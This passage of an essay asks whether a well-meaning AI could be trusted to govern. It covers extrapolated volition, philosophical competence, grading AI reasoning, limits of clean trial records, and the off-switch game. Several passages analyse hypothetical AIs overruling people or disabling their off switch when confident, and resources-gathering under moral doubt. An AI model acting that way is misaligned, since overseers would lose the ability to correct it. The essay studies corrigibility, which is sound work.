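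Shared errors are especially likely when those who suffer from them cannot object. Forethought gives the example of chickens. People kill around 200 million of them a day, and if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this may be a moral catastrophe, but they cannot protest or organise. Designers could also make digital minds that never complained about their treatment. More human writing would not bring an AI closer to the truth about such cases if most of it contained the same mistake.

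The post also raises the worry that even if the AI and people agree about every case they have discussed, and about what is good in the world as it is, they may still disagree about the plans the AI finds by searching hard for whatever seems best to it. Suppose that one possible plan in a million looks wonderful to the AI and would horrify people. Inspectors who tested 1,000 ordinary plans would have only a 0.1% chance of coming across one. An AI that searched ten million plans would find about ten on average, and if they looked better to it than all the others, it would choose one of them.

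Some evidence suggests that AI models' grasp of human values is more than superficial. Training a model on another AI's rankings of its answers sometimes works better than training it on human rankings. The post points out that this would be hard to explain if the models only appeared to understand what makes an answer good. But ranking a few answers to an ordinary question is a much milder search than looking for the best possible policy for a planet.

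The author also concedes that human judgment may be no safer. A powerful enough search for plans that people would judge to be good would probably find some that only seem good, so the search itself may be a bigger problem than whose values guide it. That is a reason to limit how far a governing AI searches beyond familiar policies, even when people approve the final choice.

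## Would reflection lead a well-meaning AI to better values?

Limiting how far an AI searches would reduce the harm from wrong values but would not improve the values. One proposal for improving them is to have the AI work out what people would want after much more thought and act on that, rather than give it a finished list of values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the best-known version of this proposal. It begins with a hypothetical man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. An AI that gave him box A would do what he asked but would not help him get the diamond. Fred has decided on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

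Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to do for humanity what a good friend would do for Fred. Other people's plans at the time mostly consisted of a few great moral principles, with no way to correct them if they were wrong. He feared that some ordinary practice of today would horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us, and that a fixed list of principles would preserve it.

Before the AI can start, its designers have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive at the time. He argues for this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear ruining the world with it. Advising them to adopt his morality would be pointless, because they would refuse. He could usefully advise them to distrust their present views, ask what they would think if they were wiser, and include the whole world in the calculation. They would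 give him the same advice, so he should follow it too.

That is a good argument against programmers favouring themselves, but it doesn't cover beings who can't give advice. Yudkowsky lets the first group decide later whether to admit chimpanzees, for example. A group that cared nothing for animals or digital minds might never admit them. Infants are difficult too, since nothing in a six-month-old's mind may point towards becoming an adult human. This is one reason he extrapolates humanity as a whole instead of granting each individual's wishes separately. Another is that a collective process could later let individuals go their own way, but a process that began with separate individuals could not be reversed.

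The AI then predicts what these people would want after four changes:

- If they *knew more*, they would correct mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes.
- If they *thought faster*, they would find better ways to get what they want. A resident of the river basin who supports a new dam might, after another week's thought, prefer to keep houses off the flood plain.
- If they were *more the people they wished they were*, they would lose motives they reject. Fred plans to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but he really hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would leave the plan out of Fred's volition.
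- If they *had grown up farther together*, they would have influenced one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a cell.

Designers also have to decide how far to take these changes, and two designers with equally good motives could stop at different points. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the person couldn't understand the result at all. He thinks people should stop at short distance with their friends, and accept a friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. But a short-distance extrapolation of a slave-owning society might well have kept slavery, while a long-distance one could produce a world that nobody alive would recognise as good.

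The third change raises a further problem, because the AI needs some idea of what makes a person wiser or better. Yudkowsky would start with each person's present idea of wisdom, ask what idea they would hold if they knew more, and then repeat the process from there. Different starting ideas could therefore lead to different stable end points, which he accepts as long as each is a nice place to live. But judging whether an end point meets that condition requires the values that the process was meant to find.

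### Combining the wishes

Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, not by simple majority vote. Coherence depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how self-consistent it is. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

He gives no formula, and the result can depend heavily on which one the designers choose. Suppose a wish counts for the share of people who hold it multiplied by its strength, and is halved if it is muddled. If the 60% have a muddled wish of strength 1, they count for 0.3. If the 10% have a clear wish of strength 10, they count for 1 and win. But if the designers cap strength at 2, so that fanatics can't dominate, the 10% count for only 0.2 and lose. An AI could care equally about everyone in both groups and still need someone to tell it whether to apply the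 cap.

The proposal makes it easier to stop things than to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Under the same rule, a predicted objection to flooding a valley would need much less agreement than a plan to flood it.

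Two days after writing these rules, he decided they should not be fixed at the start. If changing the rules also required compromise, people might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. So the designers have to weigh caution about new policies against the ability to correct their own mistakes.

Where extrapolated wishes conflict or are too hard to predict, the AI should leave people's options open. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky would let it first try a slightly different procedure, such as extrapolating further, but he accepts that the final answer might be that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

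He expects more agreement than there is now, because some disputes rest on factual errors and hatreds tend to cancel out. Two peoples who hate each other have opposing wishes, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This reasoning is plausible for feuds, but it gives less hope for disputes like the one between the total and critical-level views of population, where both sides may wish everyone well.

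Agreement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might coherently want a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or might exclude the 20% from the process altogether. He calls this "a real possibility" but won't write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent it, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead, a person called the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to go ahead, and perhaps try again once or twice, but could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves.

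Yudkowsky guessed that extrapolated humanity would ask only for emergency help and a small set of background rules, not an AI that managed people's lives. He also said the programmers' sincerity would not be enough, since "honest goodness does not guarantee a good outcome".

### Philosophical competence as a separate requirement

To extrapolate Fred's moral views over fifty years of study, an AI has to distinguish arguments that should change his mind from arguments that would change it but shouldn't. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has long argued that this ability is a separate requirement for a good outcome.

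In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Dai at first saw three ways to get the answers. People could find them in advance and give them to the AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into the AI. Or the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people, perhaps by simulating them.

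Other people later suggested two more. Humanity could stop technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands of years or more on reflection. Or AIs could remain corrigible to their users, and enough of those users might care about getting the philosophy right. Good intentions in the AI aren't enough to make any of the five work. For instance, a well-meaning AI that learned philosophy from people would learn their bad habits of argument as well as their good ones.

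The second route requires progress in *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophers do when they reason and why any of their methods should work. Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* asks why almost nobody works on it and describes four people Dai had spoken to. The first expected the first aligned AI to create digital copies of human minds and defer to them on philosophy. The second had an unpublished plan and no time to discuss it. The third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to working on the AI's motives. Dai concluded that humanity was far from having the problem under control.

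A commenter on the post doubted that there was a problem to solve. The commenter argued that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought this possibility made the matter more urgent, because if philosophy has no right method, an AI will not discover one for people, and they need to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate to something smarter than themselves.

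In June 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about, among other topics, whether AI's philosophical and strategic ability will inevitably lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. Developers can test whether a program runs and use a computer to check a proof, so they can reward a model for being right. They have no such signal for an essay on population ethics, which is a reason to expect some lag.

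### Doubts that alignment training could suppress

Dai has also argued that making an AI more aligned could make it worse at philosophy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true, is unsolved. Every proposed answer faces serious objections.
2. A competent reasoner should therefore be uncertain which answer is right.
3. On some plausible answers, an AI should not always do what people want. If there are objective moral truths, they probably take priority over people's wishes. If an agent's real values are instead whatever it would endorse after long reflection, then the AI's real values may not match any human's.
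4. So a competent AI can't be certain that it should always do what people want.
5. Training that rewards complete commitment to people's wishes tends to penalise the reasoning that leads to this doubt.

The training might convince the AI that there are no moral truths, since that position leaves it the least to doubt. Or the AI might discuss moral uncertainty intelligently but never apply it to its own values. In either case, its motives could be as good as before, but people would be relying on moral reasoning that the training had damaged.

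Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does, which seems true of current designs. Dai's inference from uncertainty to a lack of commitment is weaker. A judge can doubt that a law is just and still apply it reliably, so training might reward reliable conduct and leave the AI free to doubt. But Dai thinks a competent agent that is very uncertain about morality should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until philosophy has advanced. In the river basin, such an AI might tax two million people heavily for a purpose it could not yet describe.

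The conflict is less severe if the AI's motive is to do good rather than to do what people want, because it then has no commitment that moral doubt could threaten. In an interview with Forethought, Adelstein leaned towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good, and expected this to converge eventually with what people would want on reflection. If so, the choice may matter little in the long run, but in the meantime an AI seeking objective goodness could overrule every resident of the basin because of a theory it later gave up.

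One reader replied to Dai that the work could be divided among several systems. Some could research philosophy without thinking of themselves as agents who must act on the results. Others could use that research to plan strategy for human institutions, and the rest could be tools that follow instructions and make no claim to philosophical skill. The reader was unsure whether this would remove the conflict or only move it, but at least no system would have to be both a free-thinking philosopher and a loyal servant. People would still have to decide which findings to act on, and that would take some philosophical competence. The division also suits task-limited AIs much better than a sovereign.

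### Competence that comes with intelligence

The optimistic view is that an AI clever enough to govern would also be good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues for this by analogy with human evolution. Solving puzzles about the nature of time didn't help our ancestors leave more descendants, but evolution selected for a general ability to reason, which also works on philosophy. Developers who train AIs to think clearly about important subjects would be aiming at philosophical skill much more directly than evolution did.

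The essay adds that people know things they can't check directly. For example, they know that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, complete with false memories, and that stars too distant for anyone to see still exist. Whatever lets people know this could presumably work in a machine. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so a capable AI could do it quickly.

The analogy supports the claim that general intelligence helps, but it offers less evidence about the hardest questions. Nearly everyone agrees that the universe is more than five minutes old. The essay also counts the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle, as something its author knows, but grants that philosophers disagree about which such answers anyone knows. People with the same evolved ability to reason have argued about ethics for thousands of years and still disagree about when many small benefits justify a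 grave loss.

An AI might also lack something that moral reasoning needs. If it can't feel pain, it may not be able to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the AI could learn the right judgments from human writing, as current models appear to have done, or that people could build conscious AIs for the purpose. A superintelligence would presumably lack some common human biases, such as the tendency to care no more about a million victims than about a thousand because both numbers are hard to picture.

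His 60% estimate covers only what is possible in principle, so the chance that a particular AI, installed by a particular date, would find the right moral answers must be lower. He is unsure whether general intelligence would bring philosophical skill, because he worries that reasoning may yield only consistency. He also considers that an ideal follower of Kant, who judges acts by rules that everyone could adopt, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare. In that case, more philosophical skill would not bring their views closer together.

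### Two consistent reasoners

Suppose that two AIs both want the basin's residents to fare well, agree on all the facts, and begin with these three beliefs:

1. It is right to build a road that saves two million people a few minutes a day, even though a few of them will die on it.
2. It is wrong to flood a village of 400 people to make heating slightly cheaper for two million.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

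The beliefs can't all be true, because the first two imply a relevant difference that the third denies. Each AI therefore gives up the belief it is least sure of. One AI has 95% confidence in the first and third and 80% in the second, so it gives up the second and floods the village. The other has 95% confidence in the second and third and 80% in the first, so it leaves the village alone and stops building roads. Both are now consistent. If they keep reflecting, each will revise its other beliefs to fit and become more confident in its answer.

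A third AI might give up the third belief, on the grounds that drivers choose to take a risk and the villagers do not. That may well be the best answer, but it is no more consistent than the other two.

Philosophers call this back-and-forth adjustment of judgments and principles *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method starts from judgments a person holds. Critics object that if those judgments have no credibility at the start, making them consistent won't give them any. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* replies that the method does not rely on coherence alone, because carefully considered judgments already have some credibility, though any of them may be wrong. An AI trained on human writing can use this defence, since it starts from judgments that many people have considered carefully. But this defence is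 weak on subjects such as the treatment of animals, where most of those people may share the same mistake.

Coherence over time doesn't solve the problem either. Petersen's Hortense, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, seemed irrational because she is horrified when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes that the philosopher Sharon Street, who has defended such indifference, separates different ways of understanding the case. If the agent's preferences change at midnight, her earlier and later selves conflict. But we can also imagine a Hortense who doesn't mind agony on Tuesdays even while she is feeling it. She never has to hire thugs to drag her to the surgeon, and her plans are consistent with one another. Most people would still think she was making a terrible mistake.

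### If there are no moral facts

Calling Hortense mistaken, however, assumes there is something for her to be mistaken about. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai sets out six views about this and considers them all plausible. They have very different consequences for an AI that tries to improve its values by reflecting.

| Possibility | What reflection could achieve |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover and follow them | The AI could discover better values, and other advanced minds would tend to agree |
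| Such facts exist and can motivate, but they compete with a mind's other drives | The AI could discover them but might still not act on them fully |
| No values are right for everyone, but there is a right way to turn a person's conflicting feelings into consistent preferences | The AI could work out the right preferences for each person, if it found the method |
| There is no right method, but each person's reflection settles on one result | The AI could predict each result, though different people's might conflict |
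| Reflection leads to different results depending on accidents, such as whether someone had coffee first | There would be no single result to predict |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | No standard would show that one way of reflecting was better than another |

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky said his view was the third or fourth possibility. Coherent extrapolated volition fits both fairly well because it derives values from people rather than from the universe, but it would have great trouble with the fifth.

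Whether people would agree after reflection is a separate question from whether moral facts exist. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that someone who believes in moral facts and someone who doesn't could both predict that all humans would end up with the same ideals, or both predict that they never would. Psychologists could therefore study how people's values change on reflection without first settling metaethics.

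Forethought doubts that people would agree, whether or not there is a correct moral view. If there is one, it may be too alien to motivate them. If there isn't, people who start from different values are unlikely to converge on the same highly specific ones. Bentham's Bulldog sees one advantage for the AI if moral truths are simply facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, because it could check its answers by predicting what they would value. But it would need to know which conditions are ideal, and under the fifth possibility, small differences in those conditions change the answer.

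Suppose the AI simulates the basin's residents debating a new weir. If they hear the engineers first, 55% end up in favour, but if they hear the fishing families first, only 40% do. Neither order is the correct one, so the AI decides the policy when it chooses the order, however much it wants to respect the residents' considered wishes. The residents could instead hold the debate themselves. Accidents, such as who happens to speak first, would still affect the result, but the AI would not choose them.

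Yudkowsky did not think people should defer to their extrapolated wishes. He saw no moral authority in them and felt no obligation to change his opinions to match them. He wanted people to work out their own philosophy, because otherwise they might one day ask the AI what they would conclude and learn that they knew no method except asking it.

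## Can people check judgment that is better than their own?

If an AI tells the basin's residents what they would conclude after long reflection, they have no way to check the answer. They can check its flood forecasts against what the river does, even if they can't follow the model that produced them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if nobody has access to the answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most of ethics is conceptual in this sense, and so is much long-range policy, such as whether to move a village for the sake of people who will be born in a century. Cooper and colleagues think a powerful AI with good motives could in principle reach correct judgments without human oversight where there is an uncontroversial standard of truth, but good motives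 give no such assurance on conceptual questions.

### The credentials problem

Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty, called the *credentials problem*, with human experts. There may well be moral experts, but the people who need their advice on a hard moral question can't identify them, because they don't know enough to tell whether the advice is right.

In medicine, qualifications solve most of this problem, because someone can check whether trained doctors' patients recover more often. Philosophy has no similar check. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people gain it, but they disagree about what that expertise consists of. One proposed condition for a handoff is a survey asking philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy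 than the best humans. The disagreement weakens this condition, because philosophers could all answer yes and mean different things.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, examiners would need to know which theory is best before they could certify an AI as a moral expert, but that is one of the questions they would want the AI to answer.

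Examiners could instead check whether the AI agrees with them. This would expose a very bad AI, but an AI with better judgment than the examiners must sometimes disagree with them. Suppose the examiners answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly. An AI that answers all 100 correctly disagrees with them on ten. An AI that shares their ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own also disagrees with them on ten. The examiners can't tell the better AI from the worse one by counting disagreements.

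### Grading the argument instead of the answer

People could learn more by asking for reasons. Cooper and colleagues believe that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions. For example, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is true, but a reader can see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is irrelevant to a version that covers only finite cases. The researchers collected 951 objections to positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. Experts scored each objection on criteria including how central its target was to the position, how well the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct.

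To find out how far the experts agreed, four to six of them separately scored 52 objections and then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can recognise good reasoning for a conclusion they reject. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, supplied most of the ratings in the whole collection, and the authors concede that different raters might have produced different results.

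*MoReBench* (2025) grades reasons in a similar way, but on moral dilemmas. Its 1,000 scenarios include some where a person asks an AI for advice and some where an AI has to act alone. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for grading answers, such as whether an answer identifies a particular consideration or explains how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that badly damages an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another AI then checks which criteria an answer meets.

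The designers also checked whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for one choice and another group did the same for the opposite choice. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a good result for a test of reasoning, because many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. But it also means an AI that weighed everything carefully and then flooded the village might score as well as one that spared it.

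Examiners can also look for contradictions, which show that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks one copy of a model how probable a claim is, and another copy how probable it is that the claim and a second one are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. If it is, the examiners have caught an error in a model that may be much cleverer than they are. If the model passes, they have learned only that it is consistent, and consistent reasoners can still reach opposite conclusions about the village.

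The index combines this test with argument grading and a set of decision theory questions. In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. The researchers estimate that a model could score at most about 91, because the human ratings contain some noise. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so AIs may soon judge arguments about as well as these experts do.

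### A ladder of graders

If people can recognise reasoning somewhat better than their own, they might be able to build on that ability in stages. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the escalating ladder:

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on their skill at philosophy, and developers modify the AIs to earn better grades.
2. The result is a generation of AIs somewhat better at philosophy than their graders.
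3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders would judge the reasoning by its quality, not by whether they agreed with it, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion might show that the reasoning had gone wrong. Developers could also build several ladders and put the most trust in conclusions common to all of them.

The plan assumes that every grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. People can do this, at least up to a point. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that recognising good work might, at some level, stop being easier than producing it, but would be surprised if this happened abruptly.

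Chess programs have also improved generation by generation, but each new program can play the old one, so the result doesn't depend on the old program's opinion of the new one's moves. In philosophy, the old generation's opinion is the only evidence that the new one is better. Suppose each generation grades the next, and each grader independently has a 95% chance of recognising a real improvement. The chance that all the judgments are right over twenty steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even at 99% per step it is only 82%, and if a step did go wrong, nobody would know which one.

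The graders' tastes could also carry over from one generation of AIs to the next. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The discussion also raised the possibility that graders would reject moral conclusions that seem weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre. Penalising strange conclusions may teach later AIs to avoid strange truths about, say, wild animals, but never penalising them would mean ignoring one of the few signs of bad reasoning that graders have.

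An error from the first of Cooper and colleagues' studies shows what a faulty grader might reward. The argument under discussion is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. An objector replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection sounds right, but the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, because anyone who says that all her beliefs are true is endorsing her moral beliefs too.

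Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. An AI trained on that grade would learn to make the same mistake. Newer models are better at grading, but on the higher steps of the ladder, plausible mistakes could be ones that no human would notice.

### How well AIs match expert judges

After the first step of the ladder, AIs do all the grading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether current models can stand in for human experts as judges of research proposals in AI safety. The test measures judgment about research, not morals, so a good score would not show that a model could govern well. But in both judging research and governing, nobody can quickly look up the right answer.

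Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal. When comparing two proposals for the same problem, the researchers at first agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgment, other researchers agreed with it 68% of the time.

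Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and nearly all the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. There are also signs that the models could do better. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different problems. On pairs that addressed the same problem, models paid too much attention to how closely each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers swapped the order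 of the two proposals, some models' estimates of each one's chance of winning changed by up to 25 percentage points.

The human judgments were hurried. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each set of 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

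More time would not have removed every disagreement. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the discussions and traced 17% of the disagreements to misread proposals, which discussion can easily correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and experiments might settle those. But 21% arose because researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Disputes about how to weigh a village against cheaper heating are of this last kind.

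A test that measures agreement with people also can't show that an AI is better than they are. Suppose two researchers are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives a q of about 0.87. A perfect judge would agree with the researchers' choices on about 87% of the pairs, while an AI that copied all their mistakes would agree on 100%. If the researchers share some mistakes, their agreement with one another overstates how often they are right, and a perfect judge would score even lower. So the test can show that an AI falls short of the researchers, as current models do, but a score above theirs would be hard to interpret.

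### Choosing a reasoner by its results

A plan from the researcher Carl Shulman would rely less on human opinions. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan for getting AIs to reason well about philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different *epistemic constitutions*, or sets of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how much they trust intuitions about particular cases relative to general principles, and in how strongly they prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data more closely.

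The AIs would then compete on questions whose answers people can check, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. People would ask the winners their moral questions. The plan assumes that the rules of reasoning that work best on checkable questions also work best on moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this may be false. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions.

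The contest could also end in a tie that it could not break. Suppose two AIs forecast floods and prove theorems equally well. One gives great weight to the intuition that it is wrong to drown a village for cheaper heating, and the other dismisses that intuition as a bias towards familiar places. This difference never affects a flood forecast or a proof, so asking more checkable questions would not show which AI to trust about the village. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several winners, which would reduce the influence of any one AI's peculiarities. But if the winners disagreed about the village, people would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

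There is some evidence that success on checkable questions carries over to conceptual ones. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were usually better at judging arguments. On their measure of ranking errors, where random guessing scores 0.173 and lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.080 and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.158.

Letting models reason at length before answering gave mixed results. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Developers have trained this skill mainly on mathematics and programming, and the researchers' best guess is that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. *MoReBench* likewise found that scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science did not predict how well models reasoned about moral dilemmas.

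Skill at one kind of uncheckable question may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but did little better than chance at judging research proposals. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees, although they led its index of general capabilities. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about GPT-6.2 Astra, complaining in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

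None of this refutes Shulman's plan, which concerns much more capable AIs and would select them for how they reason, not just for what they can do. But nobody can test its main assumption directly, because that would require checking the winners' answers to questions that people can't check. The closest substitute is to choose the winners in one checkable field and see how they do in a very different one. If the rules of reasoning that did best in mathematics also did best at forecasting elections, that would be some reason to trust them on those questions too.

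### What a clean record proves

People might give up on judging the AI's reasoning and watch what it does instead. Suppose it makes 300 trial decisions and examiners find nothing wrong. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at a higher failure rate the chance would be even lower. The examiners can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

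If an AI has no failures in its trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. That limit falls slowly compared with the number of decisions the AI would make in government, which might be 100,000 a year.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
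| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Ten failures a year might be acceptable if they concerned parking fines, but one could be too many if it drowned a village.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but an AI with a mistaken theory tends to make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind. If the 300 decisions were of only ten kinds, and the AI always got a given kind either right or wrong, the examiners would have only ten independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 26% of the kinds of decision they had sampled from.

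The examiners also have to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean trials is 2% instead of 1%. If a kind of mistake always looks right to them, they can't learn how often the AI makes it, even from a million clean trials. This is the credentials problem again, because the examiners rely on their own moral judgment to decide what counts as a failure.

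The result also applies only to cases drawn from the same range as the trials. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit to its own alignment tests in a September 2026 note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The range is certain to change when an AI begins to govern. It will face decisions that nobody would have let it make during a trial, and some that no government has ever faced. People could not use three hundred sound decisions about clinics and roads to put an upper limit on how often it would be wrong about whether to flood a valley.

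## Would a well-meaning AI accept correction when it is wrong?

If trials can't rule out a serious mistake, people need to be able to stop the AI when it makes one. A well-meaning AI has a reason to let them, since they may know something about their own good that it doesn't. But that reason gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident in its judgment, whether or not it is right.

### The off-switch game

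*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple model of a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how good its plan is for her. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the plan and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

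Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the AI defers to someone who can tell good plans from bad ones, she allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Because the AI wants what is best for her, it defers.

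Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human judges perfectly, the gain from deferring is

min{P(good) × average benefit if good, P(bad) × average loss if bad}

which here is min{9, 5}, or 5. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out either way.

The argument works only if the human's decision carries information about the plan. If a lightning strike had a 10% chance of switching the AI off, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, which is less than the 4 from acting at once. A decision by a human with poor judgment carries more information than the lightning but less than a decision by a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

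How much human error the AI should tolerate depends on its confidence. Suppose the judge is as likely to block a good plan as to allow a bad one.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

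If the AI were 90% confident that it was right, it would defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time. If it were 99.9% confident, it would overrule anyone who is wrong more than once in 200 decisions, which probably includes every human government.

### Mistaken certainty

Now suppose the AI has the same goal but is certain that the plan is good, when the true chance is still 90%. It expects 10 from acting alone and 10 from deferring, so it sees no gain in asking. If waiting reduces the payoff by even 0.1, it acts alone. At the true 90% chance, acting alone is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8.9, so the AI's mistake leaves people 4.9 worse off on average.

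*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more realistic account of how the AI learns what people want. When the human can make mistakes, the AI keeps its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies defers more but achieves less, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. A ruler has many actions to choose from, so a governing AI would need well-calibrated doubt, and an error in that calibration is itself the kind of mistake people might need to correct.

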